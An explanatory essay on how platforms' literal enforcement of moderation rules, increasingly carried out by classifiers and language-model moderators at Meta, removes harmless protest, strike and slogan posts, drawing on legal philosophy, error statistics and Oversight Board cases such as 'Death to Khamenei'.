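# Literal rule enforcement by automated moderators and its effect on protest groups, unions and activists

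## How a platform rule becomes a removal

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pages and accounts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X publish rules on subjects including threats, hate speech, nudity and spam, and enforce them with software and paid reviewers. Software has long done most of this work because there is too much content for people to read. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items every quarter.

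The early automated tools were spam filters, lists of forbidden words and databases of known illegal images. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes how automation then grew. Facebook wrote in 2017 that it had recently begun using artificial intelligence against extremist content. In 2020, the pandemic forced human moderators out of their offices just as social media use surged. Platforms began to rely more on automation and have not reversed the change.

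Literal enforcement is one of several ways automated moderation fails, and it especially affects people who organize protests, strikes and boycotts. It means acting on a post or account because it fits the words of a rule, although the action does not serve the rule's purpose. For example, a platform can remove a union's picket notice under a rule against violent threats because the notice contains a violent-sounding phrase. Recognizing literal enforcement takes some knowledge of how a written rule leads to a post's removal.

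### The rule, its reason and the guidance behind it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its public rules Community Standards. The standard on violence and incitement prohibits threats of violence that could lead to death or other grave harm. Its policy rationale, the stated reason for the rule, is that Meta acts where it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. The wording and the rationale usually lead to the same decision, but they lead to different ones when someone uses violent language without intending violence.

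Platforms supplement the public text of a rule with guidance for the people and systems that apply it. Some of this guidance makes the rule more specific. Meta's hateful conduct standard, for instance, prohibits slurs and defines them by the atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation they create, while a separate list specifies which words count as slurs. Other guidance allows exceptions, such as a newsworthiness allowance that lets Meta keep up a post that breaks a rule if the public interest in it is strong enough. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that reviewers may also receive extra context on words that some people use as an insult and others use for self-empowerment.

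It is hard to decide how much guidance to give human reviewers. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review selected moderation decisions, discussed this problem in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling on an Instagram account that Meta had closed over threats to a journalist. The Board wrote that too much prescription can produce "a robotic analysis" that misses or misunderstands the signs of harm, while too much discretion leads reviewers to different results on the same facts.

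### A strike notice on its way through

In this invented example, the secretary of a union branch at a parcel depot posts a notice on the branch's Facebook page on Friday evening. It shows a cartoon of a fist smashing a conveyor belt, with the words "Strike Monday, 5 a.m., Gate 4. We'll choke this depot until they bargain." The secretary is using "choke" figuratively. The order of the checks described here is simplified, but platforms use every one of them.

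The platform first checks the cartoon against a matching bank, a store of banned images or videos whose copies it removes automatically. Software turns each picture into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and looks for that string in the bank. *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that an exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar strings and so catches altered copies too. Neither kind records why somebody posted the picture. That matters a great deal for a cartoon, though hardly at all for images of child sexual abuse, which no context would make acceptable. If somebody posted the same fist last year with a threat against a named manager, and a reviewer added the image to the bank, the platform removes the union's notice too.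 After Meta removed a Colombian user's cartoon of police officers beating a person, the Oversight Board raised the concern that one mistaken entry in a bank can lead to the removal of every copy.

Even if the cartoon matches nothing, the page may still set off a behaviour trigger, an automatic restriction that responds to how an account acts rather than what it says. Meta says, for example, that its newer AI systems recognized a hijacked account from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A secretary who hands the page to the strike committee that weekend could produce the same combination.

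A classifier then scores the notice. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely content is to break a rule. Reviewers mark thousands of posts as violating or not, and the model learns to approximate their judgement. The reason for the rule can influence the model only through those labels. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate enforcement system that uses the score to delete the post, demote it (so that fewer people see it) or send it to a reviewer. Meta deletes automatically where its systems are nearly certain and queues less certain cases for people, according to *How We Review Content* (2020). If, to use invented thresholds, posts scoring above 0.95 were deleted and those between 0.6 and 0.95 were reviewed, the notice, which scores 0.7 because of the word "choke", would go to a reviewer.

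Until recently, a person would have reviewed the content next. Now the reviewer may be a language-model moderator, a large language model that decides whether content breaks a rule. Unlike a classifier, it can take the written rule as an instruction, a method known as policy-as-prompt. It can also learn from examples, and Meta has trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions.

If the notice reaches a human reviewer, it first waits in a queue. Meta ranks the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a strike notice moves up if members share it widely. Reviewers can pass difficult cases to specialists in the subject or language. The decision then becomes training data, so if a reviewer wrongly marks "choke this depot" as a threat, the system becomes slightly more likely to score similar posts wrongly.

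Suppose the notice comes down. The removal may also bring a penalty point, which Meta, awkwardly for this example, calls a strike. Meta's *Counting strikes* warns that a violation posted to a page may count against both the page and the person who manages it. Penalty strikes expire after a year, and they add up. On Facebook, for most violations, Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives this scale:

| Penalty strikes | Consequence |
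| --- | --- |
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Meta disables an account that keeps breaking rules after that. It can also disable an account for a single violation it judges egregious. On Instagram, by contrast, the Oversight Board found that the only restriction Meta places on repeat offenders before disabling them is a ban on live broadcasting. The Board also found that two of Meta's help pages contradicted each other, as one listed the 30-day restriction at five strikes and the other at ten.

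The secretary can appeal. *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a short course that Meta also offers for a first violation of many policies. Completing it erases the penalty strike. If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the penalty, but a notice about Monday morning is useful only if it is restored in time. Users can take some decisions on posts further, to the Oversight Board, but they cannot appeal a disabled account to the Board. Its first case about a disabled account, in June 2026, was a referral from Meta.

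### Counting the mistakes

Engineers describe moderation errors with a vocabulary borrowed from statistics, in which a "positive" is a post that the system treats as a violation. A false positive is a harmless post that the system removes. A false negative is a violating post that it leaves up. Take 100,000 invented posts, of which 1,200 really break a rule:

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
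| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 900 | 90 (false positives) | 990 |
| Left up | 300 (false negatives) | 98,710 | 99,010 |
| Total | 1,200 | 98,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 900 out of 990, or about 91%. Recall is the share of violations that the system caught, here 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. If the platform requires more certainty before deleting, precision normally goes up and recall goes down.

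These invented counts are close to Meta's real ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with mistaken removals making up less than 0.1% of all posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% and 92% respectively by the middle of 2026. About one removal in ten is therefore a mistake, while fewer than one post in a thousand is removed by mistake. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, an error rate below 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of mistaken removals. The rate can also jump, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

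An average like this can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 posts are strike and protest notices, all harmless, and 20 of the 90 false positives are among them. Organizers would lose half their notices, and precision would still be 91%.

Using precision to look for literal enforcement is also difficult because someone has to decide which removals were correct. If reviewers ask only whether a post fits the words of the rule, they may count "choke this depot" as a correct removal alongside the 900, and the error will never appear in the figures.

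### Language models take over the reviewing

Meta automated the initial detection of violations well before 2026. Its *How technology detects violations* reports that, for most kinds of violation, software had found more than 90% of the content Meta acted on before any user complained. The recent change affects the next stage, the judgement calls that people used to make.

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were based on large language models and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators. According to a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026),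 Meta would switch only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems, the Community Standards would stay the same, and people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta's examples of early results came from fraud, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the examples covered political or workplace speech, where the same sentence can be a threat or a slogan.

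On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and that cost was the main motive, which Meta denied. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for the work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

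Meta bases its case for the change on tests in which the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations. The models improved on both measures, which usually trade off against each other. The rise in Instagram's precision since 2025 is at least consistent with these results, although Meta does not credit the models with it. Both figures are relative, however. The models make an average of 87 mistakes for every 100 that human reviewers make, and Meta's published average does not break those mistakes down by language or rule.

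Meta employees have complained about those details. Some had already told the Financial Times that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. More spoke to the Guardian in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they described systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and "skeleton teams" too small to correct mistakes. One employee said that even people with a contact inside Meta now struggled to get help with a complicated case. bdnews24.com News Service (2026), in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. Part of the increase may come from more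 people knowing where to report takedowns, and the count does not separate takedowns caused by language models from those with other causes.

The insiders' testimony and Meta's test results can both be true, because a model may outperform the average reviewer across millions of scam posts and nude images but do worse on a slogan in Turkish. Meta told the Guardian that everyone is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless. This reply addresses the charge of bias but not the problem of literal enforcement, since a system can apply a rule's wording equally to everyone and still take down the depot workers' notice.

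The Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, gave the shift a qualified welcome in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They said it could bring fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta for regular audits and asked it to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones. In October the Board opened a study, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which draws on early, confidential access to Meta's system.

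The Board addressed that study to the whole industry because other technology companies are also moving to language models. Staff cuts also extend beyond Meta. Meta's layoffs of 8,000 people in May 2026 affected its integrity teams, and *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), compares them with the earlier case of X, which dismantled much of its trust and safety operation after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

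## What literal enforcement is and what it is not

Suppose the platform hosting the depot workers' page has this rule: "Do not say that you will beat, burn, choke or kill a target." According to the platform's published rationale, the rule is meant to prevent physical harm to people. Whether a removal counts as literal enforcement depends on whether the post fits the rule's words and whether removing it would help to prevent that harm. Four invented posts from the week of the strike cover the combinations.

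| | Removal would serve the purpose | Removal would not serve the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the words | "Picket Monday. Drive a van through Gate 4 and we'll beat you senseless." (correct removal) | "Strike Monday, 5 a.m., Gate 4. We'll choke this depot until they bargain." (literal enforcement, if the platform removes it) |
| Does not fit the words | "Picket Monday. The driver who crossed last time parks alone on Mill Lane. Let's see that he never walks again." (loophole) | "Picket Monday, 5 a.m., Gate 4. Bring a flask." (rightly left up) |

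The strike notice contains a listed verb and a target, so a moderator who removes it has read the rule correctly, but removing it makes nobody at the depot safer. A rule whose wording covers such cases is over-inclusive. Literal enforcement is the act of removing the post, so a platform with an over-inclusive rule can avoid literal enforcement if its moderators leave the notice up.

The Mill Lane post is a real threat that uses none of the four verbs. Closing that loophole tends to make the rule more over-inclusive. If the platform adds "or see that somebody never does something again", the rule covers the threat to the driver but also "Let's see that the manager never cuts our breaks again."

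Small changes in a rule's wording can move a post from one cell to another. Under a broader rule against "threats of violence", the union could answer that choking a depot is a figure of speech, not a threat. The moderator would then have misread the post, which is a different mistake. The words of a rule therefore have to include any list or guidance that the platform tells its moderators to apply, because the notice may fall outside a broad prohibition but match a list of verbs underneath it.

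### Other causes of wrongful removal

Whatever the cause, the union sees that its notice is gone and gets a message citing a rule. At least six causes other than literal enforcement can produce that result, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | How the union loses its post | What would have saved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification | The notice reads "We'll strike this depot", and a classifier scores "strike" as a threat to hit somebody | A more accurate reading of the same rule |
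| Missing exception | Policy staff agreed that figures of speech are harmless, but nobody wrote that into the rule | One more sentence in the rule |
| Missing context | A member writes "We'll burn it on Monday" under a photo of the company's pay offer, and the moderator sees only the comment | Showing the moderator the photo |
| Error in a matching bank | A reviewer wrongly banked the cartoon of the fist last year, and the software removes every copy | Deleting the entry from the bank |
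| A purpose that is too wide | The platform prohibits calls to interrupt a lawful business, because it wants to protect businesses from disruption | A different policy |
| Outside pressure | The depot's owner, a big advertiser, complains, and staff look for a rule that fits | Refusing the request |

A missing exception is the hardest of these to separate from literal enforcement, because every over-inclusive rule lacks some exception. One way to separate them is to ask who could have prevented the removal. If policy staff knew about a harmless use and didn't write an exception for it, they drafted the rule badly, and an edit will fix it. If nobody foresaw the case, only a moderator able to depart from the rule's wording could have kept the post up. If the moderator overlooked a written exception, the removal was a misclassification, because the post did not break the full rule.

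A moderator that lacks context can also appear to be enforcing rules literally. One that judges posts only by their potential harm may still remove "We'll burn it on Monday" if it hasn't seen the photo, since "it" could be a van with somebody inside. Showing the moderator the photo and asking again distinguishes the two causes. If it still removes the post only because "burn" is on the list, it is enforcing literally.

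With a matching bank, no moderator applies a rule's wording to the new post. But the original entry may have come from literal enforcement, in which case the software repeats that decision every time somebody uploads the picture.

A rule whose purpose is too broad belongs in the grid's cell for correct removals. In that case, the union objects to the platform's goal. Telling moderators to follow the rule's purpose would make things worse for the union, because they would start removing notices written to avoid the forbidden words.

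Pressure is difficult to prove because the platform can always cite the rule it used. The best evidence is a comparison with similar posts that nobody complained about. If moderators leave dozens of those up, the complaint probably explains the removal better than the rule does. The two causes can also work together, since staff can use an over-inclusive rule to justify removing almost anything.

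### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about the gap between a rule's words and its purpose, mostly through one example. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. On his view, a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". A judge can apply the law as it is to cases in the core, but has to consider what the law ought to be when deciding cases in the penumbra.

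In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal scholar Fuller (1958) replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule forbids this without knowing what the rule was for. Even the car is an easy case only because people already have a rough idea of the rule's purpose. Whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people out walking, a noisy car has to stay out.

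A second example from Fuller fits the grid almost exactly. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, evidently aimed at people who settle down there for the night. Police bring two men to court. One was a passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, who sat upright, gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Fining the passenger would be literal enforcement, while the man with the blanket falls in the loophole cell. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would really be unfaithful to the law.

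The words of a rule carry some meaning before anyone asks about its purpose, and that meaning can conflict with the purpose. Schauer (2008), another American legal scholar, argues this in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, a history of the debate. The truck is a striking example only because a truck is a vehicle. Had the patriots wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the rule applied. So the grid's two questions are separate. They would be one question only if Fuller was right that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without consulting its purpose.

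Schauer also thought the truck a slightly unlucky choice, since a truck that can no longer move is perhaps not a vehicle. The snoring passenger is a clearer example, because sleep is a physical state and the passenger was asleep. In moderation, the same sentence can resemble either case, depending on the rule. Under a rule against threats of violence, "We'll choke this depot" is like the truck, because one can dispute whether the rule's words apply. If the rule is instead a list of forbidden verbs that includes "choke", the sentence breaks it as clearly as the passenger broke the rule against sleeping.

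Hart later conceded that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose instead of its language, which narrowed his disagreement with Fuller. Fuller believed reading rules for their purpose was part of what makes something law, while Hart believed it was a choice a legal system could make. On Hart's view, a platform has the same choice.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) addresses why rules cover harmless cases. It starts from the fact that a rule is a generalization with a justification behind it. For example, a rule might let only people aged sixteen and over drive, because only responsible people should drive. Age is an imperfect stand-in for responsibility, so the rule excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. The word "choke" is likewise an imperfect stand-in for danger.

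A decision-maker can treat such a generalization as a rule of thumb, setting it aside whenever its justification does not support the result. Alternatively, the decision-maker can treat it as what Schauer calls "entrenched", taking the wording as a reason to act even when the justification does not support doing so. On this account, a generalization is a rule only to the extent that people entrench it. Literal enforcement is therefore not a malfunction. A moderator who removes the strike notice is following a rule in the full sense, even though the removal does nothing to serve the rule's purpose. DeCew, in a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, notes that Schauer does not regard over-inclusive rules as defective, but thinks a counterexample raises the question of whether to keep or revise them.

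Better drafting can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Even a precise word can become unclear when something unexpected happens, a possibility philosophers call "open texture". J. L. Austin's example was a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Platform rule-writers face a milder version of this problem whenever a movement invents a slogan.

### An experiment with speed limits

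A speed limit seems about as easy to apply literally as any rule. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), for which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using speed records from a commuter's Toyota Prius and a dataset of speed limits.

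One group of programmers was told to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The programmers did not collaborate. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets for the one-hour commute ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a typical driver. On an ordinary day, that route had at most two police cars, and often none.

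The students who followed the letter of the law, in particular, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by five or ten miles an hour. Some tolerance is reasonable, since the car in the experiment went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. Afterward, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

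The letter of the law also left a lot open. A speed limit does not specify whether a driver who exceeds it for three minutes has committed one offence or one for each speed reading in that time. The programmers had to decide, and counting every reading produced the highest totals. Penalties on platforms raise the same problem. If the union secretary copies the strike notice into twelve local groups, the platform has to decide whether that is one violation or twelve. On a scale like the one Meta uses for Facebook, one violation would bring a warning, and twelve would bring a 30-day ban on posting.

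This was a small experiment, with student programmers untrained in law, one commute and no real fines. The range from zero to one ticket per reading covers all 52 programs, so it mixes the effect of the instructions with differences between individual programmers. The experiment does show that two people who both try to apply a numerical rule correctly can write very different programs.

Even a national electoral law can leave details open to interpretation. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes running every admissible reading of Italy's electoral law on the complete data of the 2022 general election. According to a summary in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), different readings elected different deputies, and one reproduced the official result. So when a platform says its software simply applies the rule as written, it is worth asking who settled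 the details the rule left open.

### The case for enforcing the letter

The most serious reason to want moderators to follow the words of a rule is that doing so limits the power of whoever enforces it. Schauer argues that people should sometimes accept a bad result in order to deny judges, bureaucrats and police officers the authority to rewrite rules to achieve what they think, "perhaps mistakenly", is best. The US Supreme Court accepted such a result in *United States v. Locke*, where it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" although Congress had very probably meant to include the 31st. In other cases the court has departed from the words, for instance when it held that a law against obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier.

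This matters to organizers because a moderator allowed to spare the strike notice for seeming harmless is, in practice, allowed to judge which movements seem harmless. Governments and employers would then have good reason to tell the moderator that strikers are violent. They have much less room to influence a check for four verbs. People who do make threats also find it harder to get past that check by claiming to be joking.

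Enforcing a rule by its letter also lets people plan. Schauer describes a driver with family and picnic in a pickup truck who sees the sign at the park entrance and turns around, without a judge or police officer having to do anything. A union secretary who knows the list of verbs can do the same by writing "shut down" instead of "choke". *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* claims that rules work best when people treat them as binding in every case their terms cover, even though this is "not quite true". If each secretary expects an exception, the rule stops guiding anyone.

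Another argument for literal enforcement is equal treatment. When officials may choose whom to spare, their choices can be biased, as evidence from traffic policing shows. In Florida the cost of a speeding ticket jumps at ten miles an hour over the limit, and officers often write nine to give a driver a break. Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017) reports that 35% of white drivers got this break, compared with 25% of Black and Hispanic drivers. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) found that race also affects whether police stop and fine a driver for speeding. A moderator who leaves up militant language from causes that look familiar but removes it from causes that look foreign would be making the same kind of choice. Even Hartzog and colleagues, who argue against fully automated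 enforcement, count consistency among its benefits because it can reduce this kind of bias.

### The case for purpose

The first argument against literal enforcement is the harm it causes. Taking down the strike notice deprives members of information they need by Monday and protects nobody. A platform that does this thousands of times causes a good deal of harm by enforcing rules meant to prevent it.

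Automation makes the harm larger than the rule's writers may have expected. Hartzog and colleagues point out that legislators drafted many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be expensive, patchy and lenient. Once enforcement becomes cheap and complete, the same wording has a different effect, as in the example of the driver with 500 tickets. Programmers also have to settle every decision in advance, so the program cannot take into account that a speeding driver was taking somebody to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues propose deliberately keeping some inefficiency in the system, with a person reviewing any violations a machine detects and hearing appeals against any penalties a machine imposes.

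Those who favor reading rules by their purpose can also question whether literal enforcement treats everyone equally. Fuller's station statute applied to everyone who fell asleep, but it bore hardest on people with delayed trains and people with nowhere else to go. Similarly, a ban on four verbs treats a union and an employer alike when both write "choke", but it affects the union more if the union has a tradition of fiery slogans and the employer issues press releases. One reply is that the platform should rewrite the rule rather than have moderators interpret its purpose. This reply is stronger for platforms than for governments, because a company can change its rules faster. But a rewrite helps only the next strike, not the current one, and because rules have open texture, there will always be another case that the writers missed.

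Schauer's argument about power also applies differently to platforms than to courts. A judge who rewrites a statute takes power from an elected legislature. When a moderator at Meta leaves up a post that breaks a rule, voters lose nothing, because Meta controls both the rule and the moderator. The part of the argument that still applies is a serious concern that a contractor or a model may judge badly or unevenly.

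Critics of interpreting rules by their purpose fear that the practice has no limits, since anyone can describe a rule's aim broadly enough to justify any result. Schauer's distinction between consulting the justification behind one rule and deciding what would be best all things considered partly answers this objection. A moderator could be allowed to consider whether a post threatens physical harm but not whether the strike is a good idea. This limit holds only as long as the platform states the purpose narrowly and moderators do not look past it to some deeper purpose, such as public order.

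A stronger limit would let moderators use a rule's purpose to narrow the rule but not to widen it. If a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed", admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away bears and pigs widens it. It seems to Schauer that someone who narrows a rule asserts less authority than someone who widens it. Under this limit, moderators could leave up the strike notice in the grid because removing it would not serve the rule's purpose, but they could not remove a post that the rule's wording allowed.

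This one-way rule has two drawbacks. It leaves the Mill Lane threat in place until somebody rewrites the rule, and Schauer warns that the asymmetry rests on a view about which errors of official power are worse. The Florida objection also applies, because the officers there used their discretion only to spare people and still spared some groups more than others. But a traffic officer who writes nine instead of ten gives no reason, whereas a platform could require its moderators to record why a post did not threaten the harm in question. It could then compare those reasons across languages and causes, which would make the bias much easier to find but would not remove it.

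People can manipulate both approaches, by claiming an innocent purpose if they know that moderators look at purpose, or by avoiding certain words if they know that moderators look at words. The man with the blanket, for example, could have truthfully told the judge that he was awake.

Schauer treats the two extremes as ends of a continuum and describes a middle position that platforms could adopt, in which a rule has presumptive force, meaning that officials follow its words unless the reasons against doing so are strong enough. For the depot workers, that might mean that "choke" counts against a notice but that a date, a gate number and an obvious figure of speech outweigh it. This seems the most defensible position for political and workplace speech, though it inherits some bias and some unpredictability. How much of either is worth accepting depends on how often harmless posts match a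 rule's wording and who writes them. If such posts are rare and come evenly from all kinds of users, literal enforcement does little harm and treats users equally, but if they come mostly from people organizing protests and strikes, it treats users equally only in form.

### From over-inclusive rules to silenced organizers

The claim that literal enforcement falls hardest on organizers can be put as an argument with four premises.

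1. Platform rules over-include.
2. Posts and accounts used for civic organizing, such as calls for protests, strikes and boycotts, fall in the over-included area more often than other speech does.
3. Automated moderators do not correct for this.
4. Appeals come too late to repair the damage.

Therefore, literal enforcement silences organizers disproportionately.

A little arithmetic shows what each premise contributes. Let *q* be the share of a group's posts that fit the words of a rule although removal would serve no purpose. Let *c* be the share of those posts that moderators spare, and *d* the share of the resulting removals that the platform reverses too late or never. The share of the group's posts lost for good is then

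*q* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 4% for organizing posts and 0.5% for everything else, and that moderators spare half of these posts in each group. Organizers lose 2% of their posts at first, and other users lose 0.25%. Suppose also that *d* is 90% for organizers, because their notices have a date on them, and 30% for other users. Organizers then permanently lose 1.8% of their posts and other users lose 0.075%, so the organizers' rate of permanent loss is 24 times as high.

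The ratio of 24 is the product of a factor of eight from the second premise and a factor of three from the fourth. The third premise does not change the ratio here, because moderators spared the same share of posts in both groups. Better moderators would greatly reduce the number of lost posts, but organizers would still be 24 times worse off than everyone else. The third premise affects the ratio only if moderators correct for over-inclusion less well in organizing posts than in others, for example because they recognize a joke between friends more readily than a slogan.

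The first of the four premises is the safest. If Schauer is right about generalizations, nearly every rule over-includes to some degree, though his argument doesn't establish how much. The second is easier to challenge because many other people use violent words harmlessly, such as football fans who talk about murdering the other team and gamers who threaten to kill each other. If their posts fit the words of a rule as often as strike notices do, organizers have no special grievance at that step. The third premise may also be getting weaker as language models replace classifiers, depending on how those models apply a rule. Assessing the fourth requires figures comparing how long appeals take with how long a post stays useful.

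The argument also applies only to removals caused by literal enforcement. If most removed strike notices were taken down because of misclassification, bad entries in matching banks or complaints from employers, organizers may still be losing far more posts than other people, but teaching moderators to consider a post's purpose would not restore many of them.

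## Protest slogans, quoted slurs and the names of banned groups

Protesters regularly use words that platforms restrict. A crowd may chant for a ruler's death, and a poet may repeat a slur to shame the people who normally use it. A campaign against a prisoner's treatment has to name the prisoner, who may have founded a group the platform bans. People arguing about a demonstration call each other cowards. Meta's rules on threats, slurs, dangerous organizations and bullying can apply to all of this speech.

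To judge whether such speech does the harm these rules are meant to prevent, a moderator has to know what a phrase means to the people chanting it, and whether a writer is using an insult or quoting it. Moderators with long queues have little time to work this out. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), Meta said it needs "bright-line" rules to moderate at its scale, and admitted that enforcing them sometimes removes speech containing no credible threat.

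The Board's decisions document such removals well because they usually set out the rule, the confidential guidance behind it and the sequence of reviews. The decisions don't reliably show how common each kind of mistake is, since the Board selects cases for their importance.

### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in a public group supporting freedom for Iran. Khamenei's beard formed a fist around a chained, blindfolded woman in a hijab. The caption applied the Farsi phrase "marg bar" to the "anti-women Islamic government" and to Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with". Another user reported the post as hate speech, and a human reviewer removed it as a threat.

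In the rationale for its public rule on threats, Meta acknowledged that people often express disdain by calling for violence "in non-serious ways". Meta generally allowed posts wishing death on somebody, reasoning that "death" is not itself a method of violence. Confidential guidance called Known Questions reversed this for "high-risk persons", who included heads of state, election candidates, activists and journalists. Reviewers had to remove any post that combined "death to" with one of these people, whatever the rest of the post showed.

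A human reviewer removed this post by applying the hidden guidance literally. The post fitted the formula exactly, yet Meta later judged the risk of harm to be low and concluded that the poster had not meant to call for violence. The Oversight Board did not treat the removal as an enforcement error, because the reviewer had followed the guidance. But it held that the post did not break the public rule, since the slogan was not a threat in context. A reviewer with only the public rule could therefore have left the post up, whereas the hidden guidance required its removal.

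The removal was predictable because Meta had not made an exception for the slogan this time. It had previously permitted the slogan during protests over fuel prices in 2019, an election in 2021 and protests over water shortages that same year. It did so with "scaled" allowances, which cover everybody's use of a phrase for a limited period. Only Meta's internal policy teams can issue these allowances, not ordinary reviewers, and the teams had become reluctant to do so after public criticism of an earlier allowance for "death to" statements. They did issue one in September 2022 for "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered more directly threatening than the Khamenei slogan. Meta called it a "spirit of the policy" allowance, its term for an exception made when applying a rule strictly would defeat the rule's aims.

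After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the cartoon under its newsworthiness allowance but maintained that the post broke the rule. The decision covered only that post, so Meta could still remove others with the same slogan. Meta issued only 68 such allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022, while the Board thought people had used the slogan many thousands of times in the months before its decision.

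The penalties followed the same pattern. In May 2022, Meta had decided to remove the slogan without issuing a strike, but only when its internal teams made the decision. The cartoon went through the ordinary process, so its author received a strike and, because of earlier strikes, could not create posts for seven days or take part in groups for 30. Meta told the author only about the seven-day restriction. Its software closed the author's appeal without human review.

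The Board still wanted Meta to remove some "death to" posts. It thought "marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be far more dangerous, given the fatwa against the novelist and the recent attempt on his life. Similar words about American politicians during an event like the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 would also need swift removal. The Board wanted reviewers to consider how people had used a phrase in the past, whether the whole post criticized a government and whether protests were under way. This requires much more of a reviewer than checking for two words and a category of person, but several of these facts stay the same across thousands of posts, so Meta's policy staff could establish them once for each slogan.

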